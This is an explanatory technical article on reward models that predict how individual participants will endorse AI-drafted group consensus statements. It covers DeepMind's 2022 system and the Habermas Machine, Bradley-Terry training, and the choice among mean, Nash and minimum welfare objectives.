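# Reward models that predict who will endorse an AI-written group statement

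## What these systems do and the ideas they rest on

Several AI systems now write statements on behalf of groups. Each group member (participant) writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several possible statements of the group's common position (candidate statements), and a second model predicts how far each participant would endorse each one. A rule combines these predictions to select a candidate, which goes back to the participants as their group statement. The selection uses only predicted endorsement, so much depends on how accurate the predictions are and how the rule weighs one participant's predicted endorsement against another's.

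### One run from start to finish

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built an early system of this kind at the AI company DeepMind and described it in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They recruited people in the United Kingdom, put them in groups of four or five, and asked them about public policy. One question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads, and the published example uses three participants' opinions. One participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits outright because of pollution, fuel use, tyre particles and road deaths. The third was mostly content with the current limits and liked the reduced ones around schools and parks.

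A language model was given the question and the three opinions and drafted 16 candidate statements. A personalized reward model then scored every candidate once for each opinion, producing 48 scores. Each score is a predicted endorsement, an estimate of how much the writer of that opinion would agree with the candidate. The system averaged the three scores for each candidate and kept the candidate with the highest average. The winning statement was that speed limits are currently appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools, and that people need more education about how speed affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

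The statement reads like a reasonable compromise, though nobody in the example had asked for education. It includes the reasons given by the participant who wanted lower limits, but it doesn't call for lower limits.

In the last step, after the system had selected a statement, the participants gave their actual endorsement by rating it on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Bakker and colleagues also published these ratings for a question about banning smoking in the home. Three of the four participants had opposed a ban, as did the selected statement, and they answered "somewhat agree", "strongly agree" and "strongly agree". The fourth, who had wanted a ban, answered "somewhat disagree".

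### Learning a score from comparisons

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job, in this case drafting group statements. A reward model usually starts from a language model too, but developers replace the final layer with one that outputs a single number instead of text.

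To train a reward model, developers need evidence of what people like, and the usual evidence is a comparison: someone looked at two texts and preferred one. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives text *a* the score *r(a)* and text *b* the score *r(b)*, the predicted probability that a person prefers *a* is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

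If *a* scores 2 and *b* scores 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, a prediction that roughly 73 people in 100 will prefer *a*. A gap of 3 points would give 0.95, and a gap of zero 0.5. In training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person preferred *a* and 1.31 if they preferred *b*. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over thousands of comparisons.

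Only the gap between two scores matters in this formula. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as 2 and 1, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. That is harmless when ranking texts for one person, but it matters more for group statements. Bakker and colleagues always compared two statements for the same participant, so their data don't show whether one participant likes a statement more than another participant does. Someone who mildly likes every candidate and someone who loathes them all could produce identical comparisons. Bakker and colleagues assume that a high score for one person is equal to a high score for another, and they openly call this a simplification.

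The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which samples N texts, scores them and keeps the top one without changing the language model. Bakker and colleagues measured the effect of selection by comparing their full system with the same fine-tuned language model without it. On questions that divided the group, every participant at least somewhat agreed with the full system's statement in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% without selection. The gain was modest, and the fine-tuned language model alone accounted for most of the unanimity.

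### One reward for everyone, or one for each opinion

Reward models became widespread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers used to turn raw language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ordinarily, developers pool comparisons from many annotators and fit a model that gives each answer one score, regardless of who is asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) shows how this can fail with an example in which user A prefers a formal reply to a casual one and user B prefers the reverse. A shared reward model fitted to both users' preferences scores the two replies about equally, so it doesn't capture what either user prefers.

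An uneven split is worse for the smaller side. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. The Bradley-Terry formula converts those shares into a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, for the direct answer. Although this lead is narrow, a system that returns whichever answer scores higher will return the direct one every time.

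A personalized reward model computes *r*(question, opinion, statement) instead of *r*(question, statement), where the opinion is the paragraph one participant wrote. For example, the candidate that called current speed limits appropriate should score badly when paired with the opinion of the participant who wanted lower limits, and well when paired with the opinion of the participant who was content. Because the same network gives each participant a separate score, their disagreement is still represented when the system chooses a statement.

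"Personalized" is a slight overstatement. The model sees only the participant's paragraph, with no history or profile, so two people who write the same words get the same predictions however much they differ otherwise. Other designs learn from behaviour instead. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a handful of shared reward functions and uses each annotator's past comparisons to decide how to weight them for that person. This can pick up tastes that people never put into words, but it needs a set of past choices from each person. The opinion-based model can make predictions for someone new after they have typed for five minutes.

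Bakker and colleagues tested whether the system responds to participants' particular opinions or just produces agreeable prose. They left some participants' opinions out without telling them. Those participants agreed with the resulting statements less than the included participants did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73), but the two groups' ratings of how well written the statements were barely differed. So the statements depend on whose opinions are included. The test can't show how much of this effect is due to the reward model, because the language model that drafted the candidate statements hadn't received the missing opinions either.

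### Social choice, and why it needed language models

A system that makes a separate prediction for each participant needs a rule for when those predictions conflict. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules, which combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Its usual setting is an election with a short list of options known in advance. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Social Choice* that this is limiting. They describe the Brexit referendum as a choice between the status quo and a clean break, which meant voters could not choose an intermediate option even if it would have had much wider support.

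They identify two obstacles to using the theory on open-ended questions. Someone has to write options that weren't listed in advance, and then find out what people think of them without holding a new vote each time. A language model can draft the options, and a prediction model can estimate how each person would vote from what they have already written.

The rule can combine the participants' scores into one score for the group, as the average above does. A formula that does this is called a social welfare function. Alternatively, the rule can ignore the sizes of the scores and apply a voting method to the participants' predicted rankings of the candidates.

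No rule for combining people's preferences is neutral. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that when there are three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. Two of these are that no single voter dictates the result and that the group's order of two options does not depend on how people rank any other option. The theorem is about rankings, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that some theorists avoid it by assuming that strength of preference is comparable between people. Averaging scores relies on this assumption. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, call the assumption questionable and add that it may reward participants who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option.

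Ordinary preference training also has a rule for combining people's preferences, but it is implicit in the mix of annotators the company hired, and nobody has to write it down. In the group-statement systems, the rule is a separate part that the designers can state, defend and replace. This advantage applies only to how preferences are combined. A neural network predicts the preferences themselves, and participants cannot easily check how it predicted theirs.

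### Where the approach comes from

The oldest idea behind these systems is caucus mediation, in which a human mediator meets each party privately and then makes a proposal meant to be acceptable to all of them. In the AI systems, written opinions replace the private meetings.

These systems also draw on online platforms that map opinion. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes one such platform, Polis, where users post short statements and say anonymously whether they support the statements of others. Software then groups users by how they voted and looks for statements with support across the groups. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) represents the data as a "will matrix", a table with people on one side, statements on the other and votes in the cells. It notes that the newer systems use language models both to write the statements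 and to infer the table. A system that predicts votes can test a statement nobody has seen yet, whereas on Polis a user has to post a statement before anyone can vote on it.

The 2022 DeepMind model combined the two ingredients for small groups. Fish and colleagues took a more theoretical approach in 2023. They asked what an algorithm could guarantee if the language model answered certain queries perfectly, then tested how close a real model came. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, presented the best-known system, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people deliberating rationally under ideal conditions would come to agree. The system keeps the drafting model and personalized reward model of 2022, replaces the averaging with a ranked voting rule,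 and lets participants criticize the winning statement so that the system can revise it. The experiments involved 5,734 people. When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that the predicted election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the results.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of common ground that protects minorities of every size. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on the participants' behalf. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses personalized reward models to stand in for jury members.

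### What the prediction is for

These systems can use the same kind of prediction for different purposes. The 2022 model and the Habermas Machine use it to choose one statement for everybody. Participants whom that statement doesn't suit have no alternative, so the rule for combining predictions matters a great deal.

Fish and colleagues use predicted endorsements to choose a slate, a short list of statements that together represent a population. In their trial on abortion policy, the slate had five statements. Their method matches each participant to one statement, and a person can reject the other four and still count as well represented. No statement therefore has to be acceptable to everyone, and the slate may contain no common ground.

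Developers can also use predicted endorsement to train the language model that writes the statements. As in standard RLHF, the model writes a statement, the reward models score it, and training makes the model more likely to write statements that score well. Neither DeepMind system does this directly. Both use a drafting model fine-tuned on statements that people had rated as high quality, and use the predictions only in the selection step. Bakker and colleagues had a practical reason to prefer selection, since it let them switch to a different welfare function without retraining anything.

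Best-of-16 is also safer than training the language model on the reward model's scores. It only picks from 16 texts that the language model already produces, which limits the damage a flaw in the reward model can do. Training removes that limit, because if the reward model overrates some turn of phrase, the language model can learn to use it in every statement.

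## How candidates are written and each person's agreement is predicted

DeepMind's 2022 system combines a language model that drafts candidate statements with a personalized reward model that predicts who will endorse them. DeepMind trained both on answers participants gave in the same paid sessions, but used different answers for each.

### Collecting questions and ratings

Bakker and colleagues wrote 152 policy questions by hand and used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to generate 3,500 more in the same style. They checked all the generated questions and removed any that were nonsensical, too technical, unlikely to divide people, or likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, which left 2,922. They applied the last criterion especially to discussions that might affect people of a particular race, religion or sex, so the system was trained on fewer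 questions about some of the subjects where a group may most need a mediator.

The team used 2,320 of these questions for training and held back the other 602 for tests. Of the test questions, 302 came from topics that don't appear in the training set.

In each session, a group of four or five people worked through four questions. They had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, with pasting disabled. In the training sessions, they next rated six candidate statements on two seven-point scales, one for agreement and one for quality. They then rated all six again in a new order, which let the team check how consistent each person was.

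Two of the six candidates drew on all five participants' opinions, two on four and two on three. The team didn't tell participants when it had left theirs out. One benefit is that the reward model could learn from people's responses to statements written without their opinions, as well as to statements meant to suit them.

The team trained the models in two rounds. It had no fine-tuned model for the first, so it prompted the original Chinchilla with the opinions and asked for the consensus view of a citizens' jury. It used ratings of the resulting candidates to train a drafting model and a reward model. With these two models it produced better candidates, collected new ratings, and trained both models again on the combined data. It stopped there because collecting data was expensive and the second round had helped only a little.

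### Why the drafting model learns from quality

To make the drafting model, Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned Chinchilla on candidates that participants had rated highly for quality, so that it would write similar statements when given a question and a set of opinions. In the main text, they give the cut-off as an average rating of 6 out of 7, but in the appendix they specify 5 for training examples and 6 for the examples used to check progress. They had tried five cut-offs between 4 and 6, and 5 worked best. That cut-off gave them 3,880 training statements over the two rounds.

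The team deliberately left agreement out of this step because they wanted the drafting model to produce a range of positions. The reward model can only choose among the statements it gets. If most people in the sessions had opposed a sugar tax, fine-tuning on the statements with the highest agreement would have taught the drafting model to write against sugar taxes. A later group that mostly favoured one could then have received 16 candidates that all opposed it.

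The quality and agreement ratings weren't fully separate. In the second round, participants saw only candidates that the first reward model had ranked highest out of 16, so the statements this round added to the fine-tuning data had been selected for predicted endorsement before anyone rated their quality. People may also rate a statement's quality highly because they agree with it, a risk that Bakker and colleagues acknowledge.

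The instructions told participants to rate a statement's quality regardless of whether they agreed with it, and described a high-quality statement as one that is clear and coherent and justifies its position on the question. That definition probably favours a statement that argues for a position over one that sets out where the group disagrees.

### Turning ratings into a reward model

The reward model learned from the agreement ratings, after heavy filtering. Bakker and colleagues first dropped anyone whose two sets of ratings didn't match well enough, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they match no better than chance. A cut-off of 0.6 left 1,028 of the 1,524 people who had provided training data.

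They treated inconsistency as a sign of inattention, which is reasonable on a crowdsourcing platform, where some people rush through tasks. But some inconsistent raters may just have been undecided, and their reactions are presumably the hardest to predict.

Next, the team turned each person's six ratings into 15 pairs and kept only those whose ratings differed by at least two points. Ratings of 7, 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2 would yield 10 pairs, while a set of only 5s and 6s would yield none. The main text mentions only that ties were removed, but according to the appendix, the team used this stricter rule because it made the reward model train faster and predict better, even when the test included pairs one point apart.

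The first round produced 6,639 pairs and the second another 3,795, so the final reward model trained on 10,434. A single rating can appear in up to five pairs, so they contain much less information than 10,434 separate comparisons would. The model began to overfit, learning quirks of the training data, before it had gone through the full set once.

The reward model is another copy of Chinchilla, trained on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry penalty. For each pair, it scores both statements using the same question and the same participant's opinion. Unlike the drafting model, it receives only one opinion at a time, so its prediction for a participant doesn't depend on who else is in the group.

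### How good the predictions were

The team tested the reward model on pairs of statements about questions outside the training set, counting how often it gave the higher score to the statement the participant preferred. They compared the result with those of six simple rules. One rule always chose the longer statement, and the other five each used a different measure to choose the statement whose wording was closer to the participant's opinion.

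The reward model beat all six. Bakker and colleagues show the accuracies in a chart and don't give the percentages in the text, but they say the second round of training added only about 1%. They trained the model once, so they have no estimate of how much the result would vary between training runs.

So neither length nor shared vocabulary can fully explain the predictions. A reward model trained without the opinions would have been a stronger comparison, because nearly everyone likes some statements, and a model that had learned to recognise them could beat all six rules without predicting anything about individuals.

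In the exclusion test described earlier, Bakker and colleagues found that leaving out a participant's opinion lowered that person's agreement by 0.47 points, while quality ratings differed by only 0.10 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.25). The difference between the two gaps was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0036), which suggests that the excluded participants objected to the content of the statements rather than the writing.

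The 0.47 gap is an average over all the questions. On about half of them, everyone in the group was on the same side from the start, so the remaining opinions would often have made up for the missing one. The gap is probably larger on questions where people disagreed.

To isolate the reward model's share of the effect, the team would have had to give the drafting model all five opinions and withhold one only when scoring the candidates.

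### What the Habermas Machine changed

In the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues again used quality ratings to train the drafting model and preferences to train the reward model. The drafting model still had 70 billion parameters, but the reward model now had only 1.4 billion.

The 2022 work had already suggested that a smaller model might be good enough. Bakker and colleagues rebuilt their system with 1.4 billion parameters, using data that the large system had helped to create. Groups preferred the large system's statements to the small system's 59.4% of the time, a fairly narrow margin for a model 50 times the size. The small system also beat the original 70-billion-parameter model, working from a prompt alone, in about three out of four comparisons. A small reward model shortens the wait for participants, since scoring 16 candidates for a group of five takes 80 separate predictions.

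The other main change was to the training data. Participants in the Habermas Machine sessions ranked four candidates, and the team split each ranking into pairs to train the reward model. Rankings reveal preferences even among people who agree with every statement, since they still have to put one first. However, a ranking doesn't show whether someone strongly preferred their first choice or barely preferred it, and the 2022 team had found that its model learned better when close comparisons were left out.

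Tessler and colleagues used more questions, about 5,500, and trained the drafting model in three rounds instead of two, with roughly 5,000 statements in each round. They also trained the same model to revise a statement using participants' criticisms.

### Asking a general model instead

Instead of training a reward model, a developer could show a capable general-purpose model a participant's opinion and a candidate statement, and ask how much the participant would agree.

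In the supplement to their 2024 paper, Tessler and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, on this task without fine-tuning it. In one version, they gave it a participant's opinion and asked it to rank the candidates. In the other, they ranked the candidates by the probability Gemini assigned to their wording, given that opinion. Both versions did better than chance but worse than the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model.

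*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It studies summaries of many people's opinions, which are similar to group statements. The researchers recruited 4,500 people, who each wrote an opinion on one of ten questions and then judged a summary for how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was as a basis for policy. They fine-tuned a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of these responses and tested it on the other 900.

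DeliberationJudge's scores correlated with people's own judgments at about 0.48, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship. The correlation for the best prompted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 0.20. No prompted model scored above 0.4 on any of the four measures. DeliberationJudge took 0.03 seconds per prediction, while most of the others took more than 8 seconds.

That comparison favors the fine-tuned model. Six people had judged each summary, and the researchers split the responses at random, so nearly every summary in the test also appeared in the training data with other people's ratings. DeliberationJudge could therefore learn which summaries people generally liked, an advantage the prompted models lacked. Bakker and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting their data by question.

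Claude 3.7 Sonnet also dates from early 2025, and general models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may well have narrowed. Even so, the best predictor's correlation of 0.48 is modest. Some of the remaining error may be impossible for any model to remove, because a third of the 2022 raters failed a consistency check against their own earlier answers.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) report a more favourable result for prompting in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, a follow-up to the 2023 work on slates. They prompted a language model to predict 51 users' approval of statements based on the users' written beliefs, then compared the predictions with the users' votes on Polis, an opinion-mapping platform. For 84% of the users (95% interval 72.5% to 92.1%), the average predicted approval was higher for statements they had voted for than for those they had voted against.

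This task is easier than that of the DeepMind reward models. A user can pass on average even when the model gets many individual votes wrong, and statements that someone voted for and against on Polis tend to be further apart than 16 drafts written from the same five opinions. Boehmer and colleagues also tried a second prompt, which reached the same 84%. But the two prompts gave very different results for which users had the clearest preferences, with a correlation of only 0.13. The team welcomed this because it wanted to use one prompt to check the results of the other, but it is less reassuring for anyone relying on a single prompt to represent a particular person.

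An advantage of prompted models is that they can take in much more than a paragraph. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) used an AI interviewer to talk to people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work-related policies. GPT-4.1 then read each transcript, predicted the person's support for a proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave its reasons and a confidence score. Participants could see the prediction and correct it if they disagreed. In DeepMind's systems, participants judge the statements but never see the scores the reward model assigned on their behalf.

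### Using the probability of the text

The second method that Tessler and colleagues tried with Gemini predicts agreement from the probability of a statement, without asking the model about agreement. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is usually a word or part of one. After reading a participant's opinion, the model should assign a higher probability to a statement that fits the opinion than to one that contradicts it.

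Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They gave it a participant's opinion, asked for a paraphrase, and supplied the candidate statement as if it were the model's answer. For a statement with tokens *a₁* to *a_M*, the predicted endorsement is

$$s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \log p(a_k \mid \text{opinion}, a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1})$$

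Dividing by *M* keeps long statements from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. The data came from 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements each. Blair and Larson call the correlation with those ratings "still somewhat low", though it rose as they gave the model more of each person's opinion.

This method scores every token, not just the finished statement, so a system can use it to steer the text while writing. Blair and Larson checked whether the scores change at the words that matter to the user. When they told the model that a user was vegetarian and swapped "tofu" for "chicken" in a sentence about dinner, the score changed most at that word. Changing "more strict" gun checks to "less strict" had a similar effect for someone who favoured gun control.

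But people often agree with statements they would have worded differently, and a model can assign a statement low probability because of its style. One of Blair and Larson's own results looks like an example of this. They compared ways of writing group statements by measuring each statement's perplexity for the participant it fitted worst, where lower perplexity means the statement is more probable. Their best method averaged 2.87, and the original Habermas Machine's statements averaged 15.69. They suggest that the Habermas Machine may have scored badly because a different model, Chinchilla, wrote its statements. If so, the measure partly reflects which model wrote the text, and the comparison is weak evidence about which statement the participants would have preferred.

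For now, there is better evidence for fine-tuning than for prompting when developers can collect thousands of judgments from people, and on questions, similar to those the model will be used for. Prompting is easier for a new question or population, but developers would need to check its predictions against some real ratings first.

Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure, may also be the wrong way to judge a reward model. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write on behalf of participants in Habermas Machine sessions. They argue that a stand-in doesn't need to reproduce a person's exact words, as long as the group ends up with an equally good outcome for everyone. The same standard makes sense for a reward model. Pairwise accuracy counts all swapped pairs the same, but swapping a participant's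 top two candidates could change the group statement, while swapping their two least favourite has no effect if neither had any chance of winning.

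## Combining predicted scores: utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian objectives

Once the reward model has scored a candidate for every participant, the system combines those scores into one group score. In the speed-limit example, it took the average. Bakker and colleagues designed the system to support other formulas too, all from one family of social welfare functions.

### One formula for all three objectives

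For *n* people with positive scores *u₁* to *uₙ*, the group's score is

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^p + u_2^p + \cdots + u_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p} \ \text{with } p = 1 - \alpha \ne 0, \qquad W_1 = (u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n)^{1/n}$$

The parameter α ≥ 0 is the degree of inequality aversion, which determines how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone with a low score. A small gain for a person with score *u* counts in proportion to *u*^(−α). If one person has a score of 1 and another has a score of 7, the same small gain counts equally for both at α = 0. It counts 7 times as much for the person with the lower score at α = 1, and 49 times as much at α = 2.

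Three values of α give the three objectives:

- **α = 0, utilitarian.** Both exponents are 1, so the formula is the ordinary mean.
- **α = 1, Nash.** The first formula would divide by zero here, but it has a limit. When *p* is close to 0, *u^p* is about 1 + *p* ln *u*, so the bracket is about 1 + *p* times the mean of the logarithms. Raising that to the power 1/*p* gives *e* to the mean logarithm, which is the geometric mean. Taking a root doesn't change the order of the candidates, so maximizing the geometric mean is the same as maximizing the product.
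- **α = ∞, egalitarian.** Divide every score by the lowest score, *m*, and put *m* in front of the bracket. As *p* goes to minus infinity, every ratio above 1 shrinks to nothing when raised to the power *p*, while the lowest scorer's ratio stays at 1. The bracket therefore stays between 1/*n* and 1, and raising it to the power 1/*p*, which is approaching zero, takes it to 1. Only *m*, the minimum, is left.

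Bakker and colleagues chose this family because it contains every social welfare function that satisfies six standard axioms. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the same family, under the name "power mean", to study voting rules.

The objectives can disagree completely. Suppose five people have these predicted scores for three candidates:

| Candidate | Scores | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
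| A | 7, 7, 7, 6, 1 | **5.6** | 2,058 | 1 |
| B | 6, 6, 5, 5, 3 | 5.0 | **2,700** | 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 1,024 | **4** |

A has the highest mean score, B the highest product and C the highest minimum. As α increases from the mean towards the minimum, A ranks first until about 0.77, B until about 5.9, and C after that. C therefore ranks first only under a very strong aversion to inequality. At α = 5.9, a small gain for someone with a score of 3 counts about 60 times as much as the same gain for someone with a score of 6.

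### The case for each objective

The usual argument for the mean is that everyone's gains and losses should count equally. The economist John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that also supports the mean, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates it. Suppose that individuals and society both follow the standard axioms of rational choice when comparing gambles, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities.

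The main objection to the mean is that it lets some people's enthusiasm offset another person's rejection. Candidate A wins although the fifth person is at the bottom of the scale, and that person has no obvious reason to accept A as the group's position just because the other four love it. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) gives the example of a group choosing where to meet when visa restrictions may prevent some members from reaching the venue that most people like.

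Maximizing the mean can also fail to favor a compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a population in which half the people value three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. All three options tie with a mean of ½, while the product and the minimum are both highest for the middle option.

The mean does not always favor majorities. Suppose four people score one statement 3 and another 2, while a fifth scores them 2 and 7. The second statement wins on the mean, 3.0 to 2.8, although four of the five people score it lower. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, call this problem "fanaticism". The first statement wins on the product of the scores, 162 to 112.

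The egalitarian objective comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging institutions by how they treat the worst-off. It seems to suit group statements well. Blair and Larson argue that everyone should be able to agree with a consensus statement, so the natural test is whether the least satisfied person agrees. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the same objective to training a language model. It uses a separate reward model for each group of people and maximizes the lowest group's reward to avoid a bias against minorities.

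But *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that the minimum leaves out what happens to everyone else. If the scores in the table were ratings on the seven-point scale, all five people would be neutral about C. Four of them would at least somewhat agree with B, and the fifth would only "somewhat disagree". It's hard to see why a group looking for common ground would want C. Rawls also applied the principle more narrowly, to what he called primary goods rather than to everything people might care about.

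The Nash objective is named after John Nash's work on bargaining, and it values proportional gains. Raising one person from 1 to 2 is worth as much as raising another from 3 to 6, so low scorers get extra weight but can't override everyone else. Moore and colleagues tested whether people find its choices reasonable. They asked US adults to choose the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one example, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

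- $51 for one group and $1 for each of the others
- $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others
- $51 for every group

The sum picks the second proposal and the product picks the third.

When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 54% of their answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With charts, between 67% and 76% matched the product. The charts mattered a lot, because without them only 42% of answers were right even when both rules favored the same proposal, compared with 33% for guessing. The study supports using the product for dividing measurable benefits, but people may have different intuitions about a statement written on their behalf.

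The Nash product's weakness is that it requires scores with a meaningful zero. A single score of zero makes the whole product zero, however much everyone else supports the statement, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one. Moore and colleagues avoided both problems by using only outcomes of 1 or more, but a reward model's scores have no such natural starting point.

### What pairwise training leaves undetermined

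A Bradley-Terry score, where one exists, is unique only up to an added constant, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes. No comparison in the training data links one participant to another, so each person's scores can have a different constant.

Adding a constant *cᵢ* to all of person *i*'s scores can change how the candidates rank by product or minimum, but not how they rank by mean. Every candidate's mean rises by the same amount, the average of the constants.

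Suppose the reward model had given the fifth person in the table 5 more points for every candidate, so that A, B and C scored 6, 8 and 9 instead of 1, 3 and 4. It would predict the same choices for that person and incur the same training penalty. The means would be 6.6, 6.0 and 5.0, and A would still win by the same margin. But the minimums would be 6, 5 and 4, and the products 12,348, 7,200 and 2,304, so A would now also win under the other two objectives, even though the fifth person still likes it least.

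A real network is unlikely to assign constants this wildly, since it scores everyone with the same parameters. But training it on comparisons does not make a low score mean disagreement. The person with the lowest predicted score may be the one who dislikes the statement most, or just someone whose opinion produces low scores.

A different weakness of the mean is that it changes if one person's scores are stretched. Bradley-Terry training sets the gaps between a person's scores according to how reliably the model can predict which statement that person will choose. People with predictable preferences therefore get wider gaps and more influence on the mean, whether or not they care more about the result.

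*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that multiplying all of one person's scores by the same positive number never changes which candidate has the highest product of scores across people. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) treats this as a central argument for Nash welfare, because nobody has to decide how one person's units compare with another's. But the argument works only if the scores have a fixed zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack.

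These differences fit a general result in welfare economics. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that the admissible rules depend on what can be compared between people. The mean requires comparing how much people gain, while the minimum requires comparing how well off they are. Pairwise training provides no direct evidence for either comparison.

Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so a developer has to convert them to positive numbers before multiplying them, and the choice of conversion can change which candidate wins. If each score *r* is replaced with *e^r*, the product is *e* raised to the sum of the scores, so the Nash objective always picks the same candidate as the mean. Adding a large constant to everyone's scores has nearly the same effect. If everyone in the table scored 10 points higher, the products for A, B and C would be 864,688, 748,800 and 537,824, and A would win.

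One remedy would be to train the reward model to predict ratings directly. Bakker and colleagues collected seven-point ratings, which carry information about levels of agreement, but lost most of that information when they converted the ratings to pairs. People use rating scales differently, so the levels still wouldn't be perfectly comparable, but "strongly disagree" at least means something similar from one person to the next.

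### Testing selection by the mean

Most of the human tests in 2022 used the mean. Bakker and colleagues compared their full system with the same fine-tuned drafting model without selection, and with the original Chinchilla given a prompt. They tested 530 people in groups of five on familiar topics, and 267 people in groups of four on topics absent from the training data. For each group, the system with the higher average agreement won, and ties didn't count.

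The full system beat all the alternatives. In a separate test with 224 people, it beat Chinchilla 79.9% of the time when Chinchilla was prompted with worked examples and 82.0% of the time when it was prompted without them. Its advantage over the drafting model without selection was much smaller. Bakker and colleagues describe that advantage as similar to their large system's 59.4% win rate over their small one.

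A regression analysis separates the effects of fine-tuning and selection. On familiar topics, fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 1.5 compared with the prompt that included examples, and selection then multiplied them by only 1.13. On new topics the figures were about 1.4 and 1.3, so the reward model helped relatively more where the drafting model had less relevant training.

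Without selection, the full system's rate of unanimous support on divisive questions fell from 40.8% (95% interval 35.4% to 46.2%) to 31.9% (26.8% to 36.9%), no better than the two prompted versions of Chinchilla (31.6% and 33.8%). So fine-tuning increased average agreement but apparently not unanimity, and the whole gain in unanimity came from selection.

Some of that gain may be due to better writing. Participants also gave the selected statements more "excellent" ratings for quality, so the reward model may have partly learned to recognise good prose. Selecting by the mean also raised the lowest rating in the group, even though the mean gives the least satisfied person no special weight.

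### Switching objectives made no difference

A later paper by Tessler and colleagues describes the combining rule as a transparent way designers could give minorities more weight. Bakker and colleagues had tried something similar in 2022, when they changed the welfare function and measured the effect on people's ratings.

To prepare the system for the test, they had varied α at random when choosing which statements participants would rate during training, so the training data covered the whole range of objectives. In the experiment they used the mean, the product and the minimum to select statements, collected agreement ratings, and calculated all three welfare measures from those ratings. If the objectives worked as intended, the statement chosen by the mean should have had the highest average rating, the one chosen by the product the highest product, and the one chosen by the minimum the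 highest minimum.

None of the predicted advantages appeared. Of the nine comparisons (three pairs of objectives on three measures), only one had a confidence interval that excluded chance. In that comparison, contrary to the prediction, statements chosen by the mean had a higher minimum rating than statements chosen by the minimum. One such result in nine could easily be luck, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the egalitarian objective backfires.

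Bakker and colleagues think the objectives may be too closely correlated to tell apart, since selecting by the mean already helps the least satisfied person. This is plausible because about half the questions in the main tests weren't divisive, and a clear, sensible statement will often have the highest mean, product and minimum at once.

Moore and colleagues offer some outside support from three existing datasets of moral and social judgments, where they report that the sum and the product disagreed 0.7%, 1.0% and 15% of the time. The last figure seems to be an error, because their counts, 1,521 out of 98,694, come to 1.5%. But disagreement should be more common with 16 candidates than in these simpler choices. When they generated random scores for three groups and three proposals, the two rules disagreed 17% of the time.

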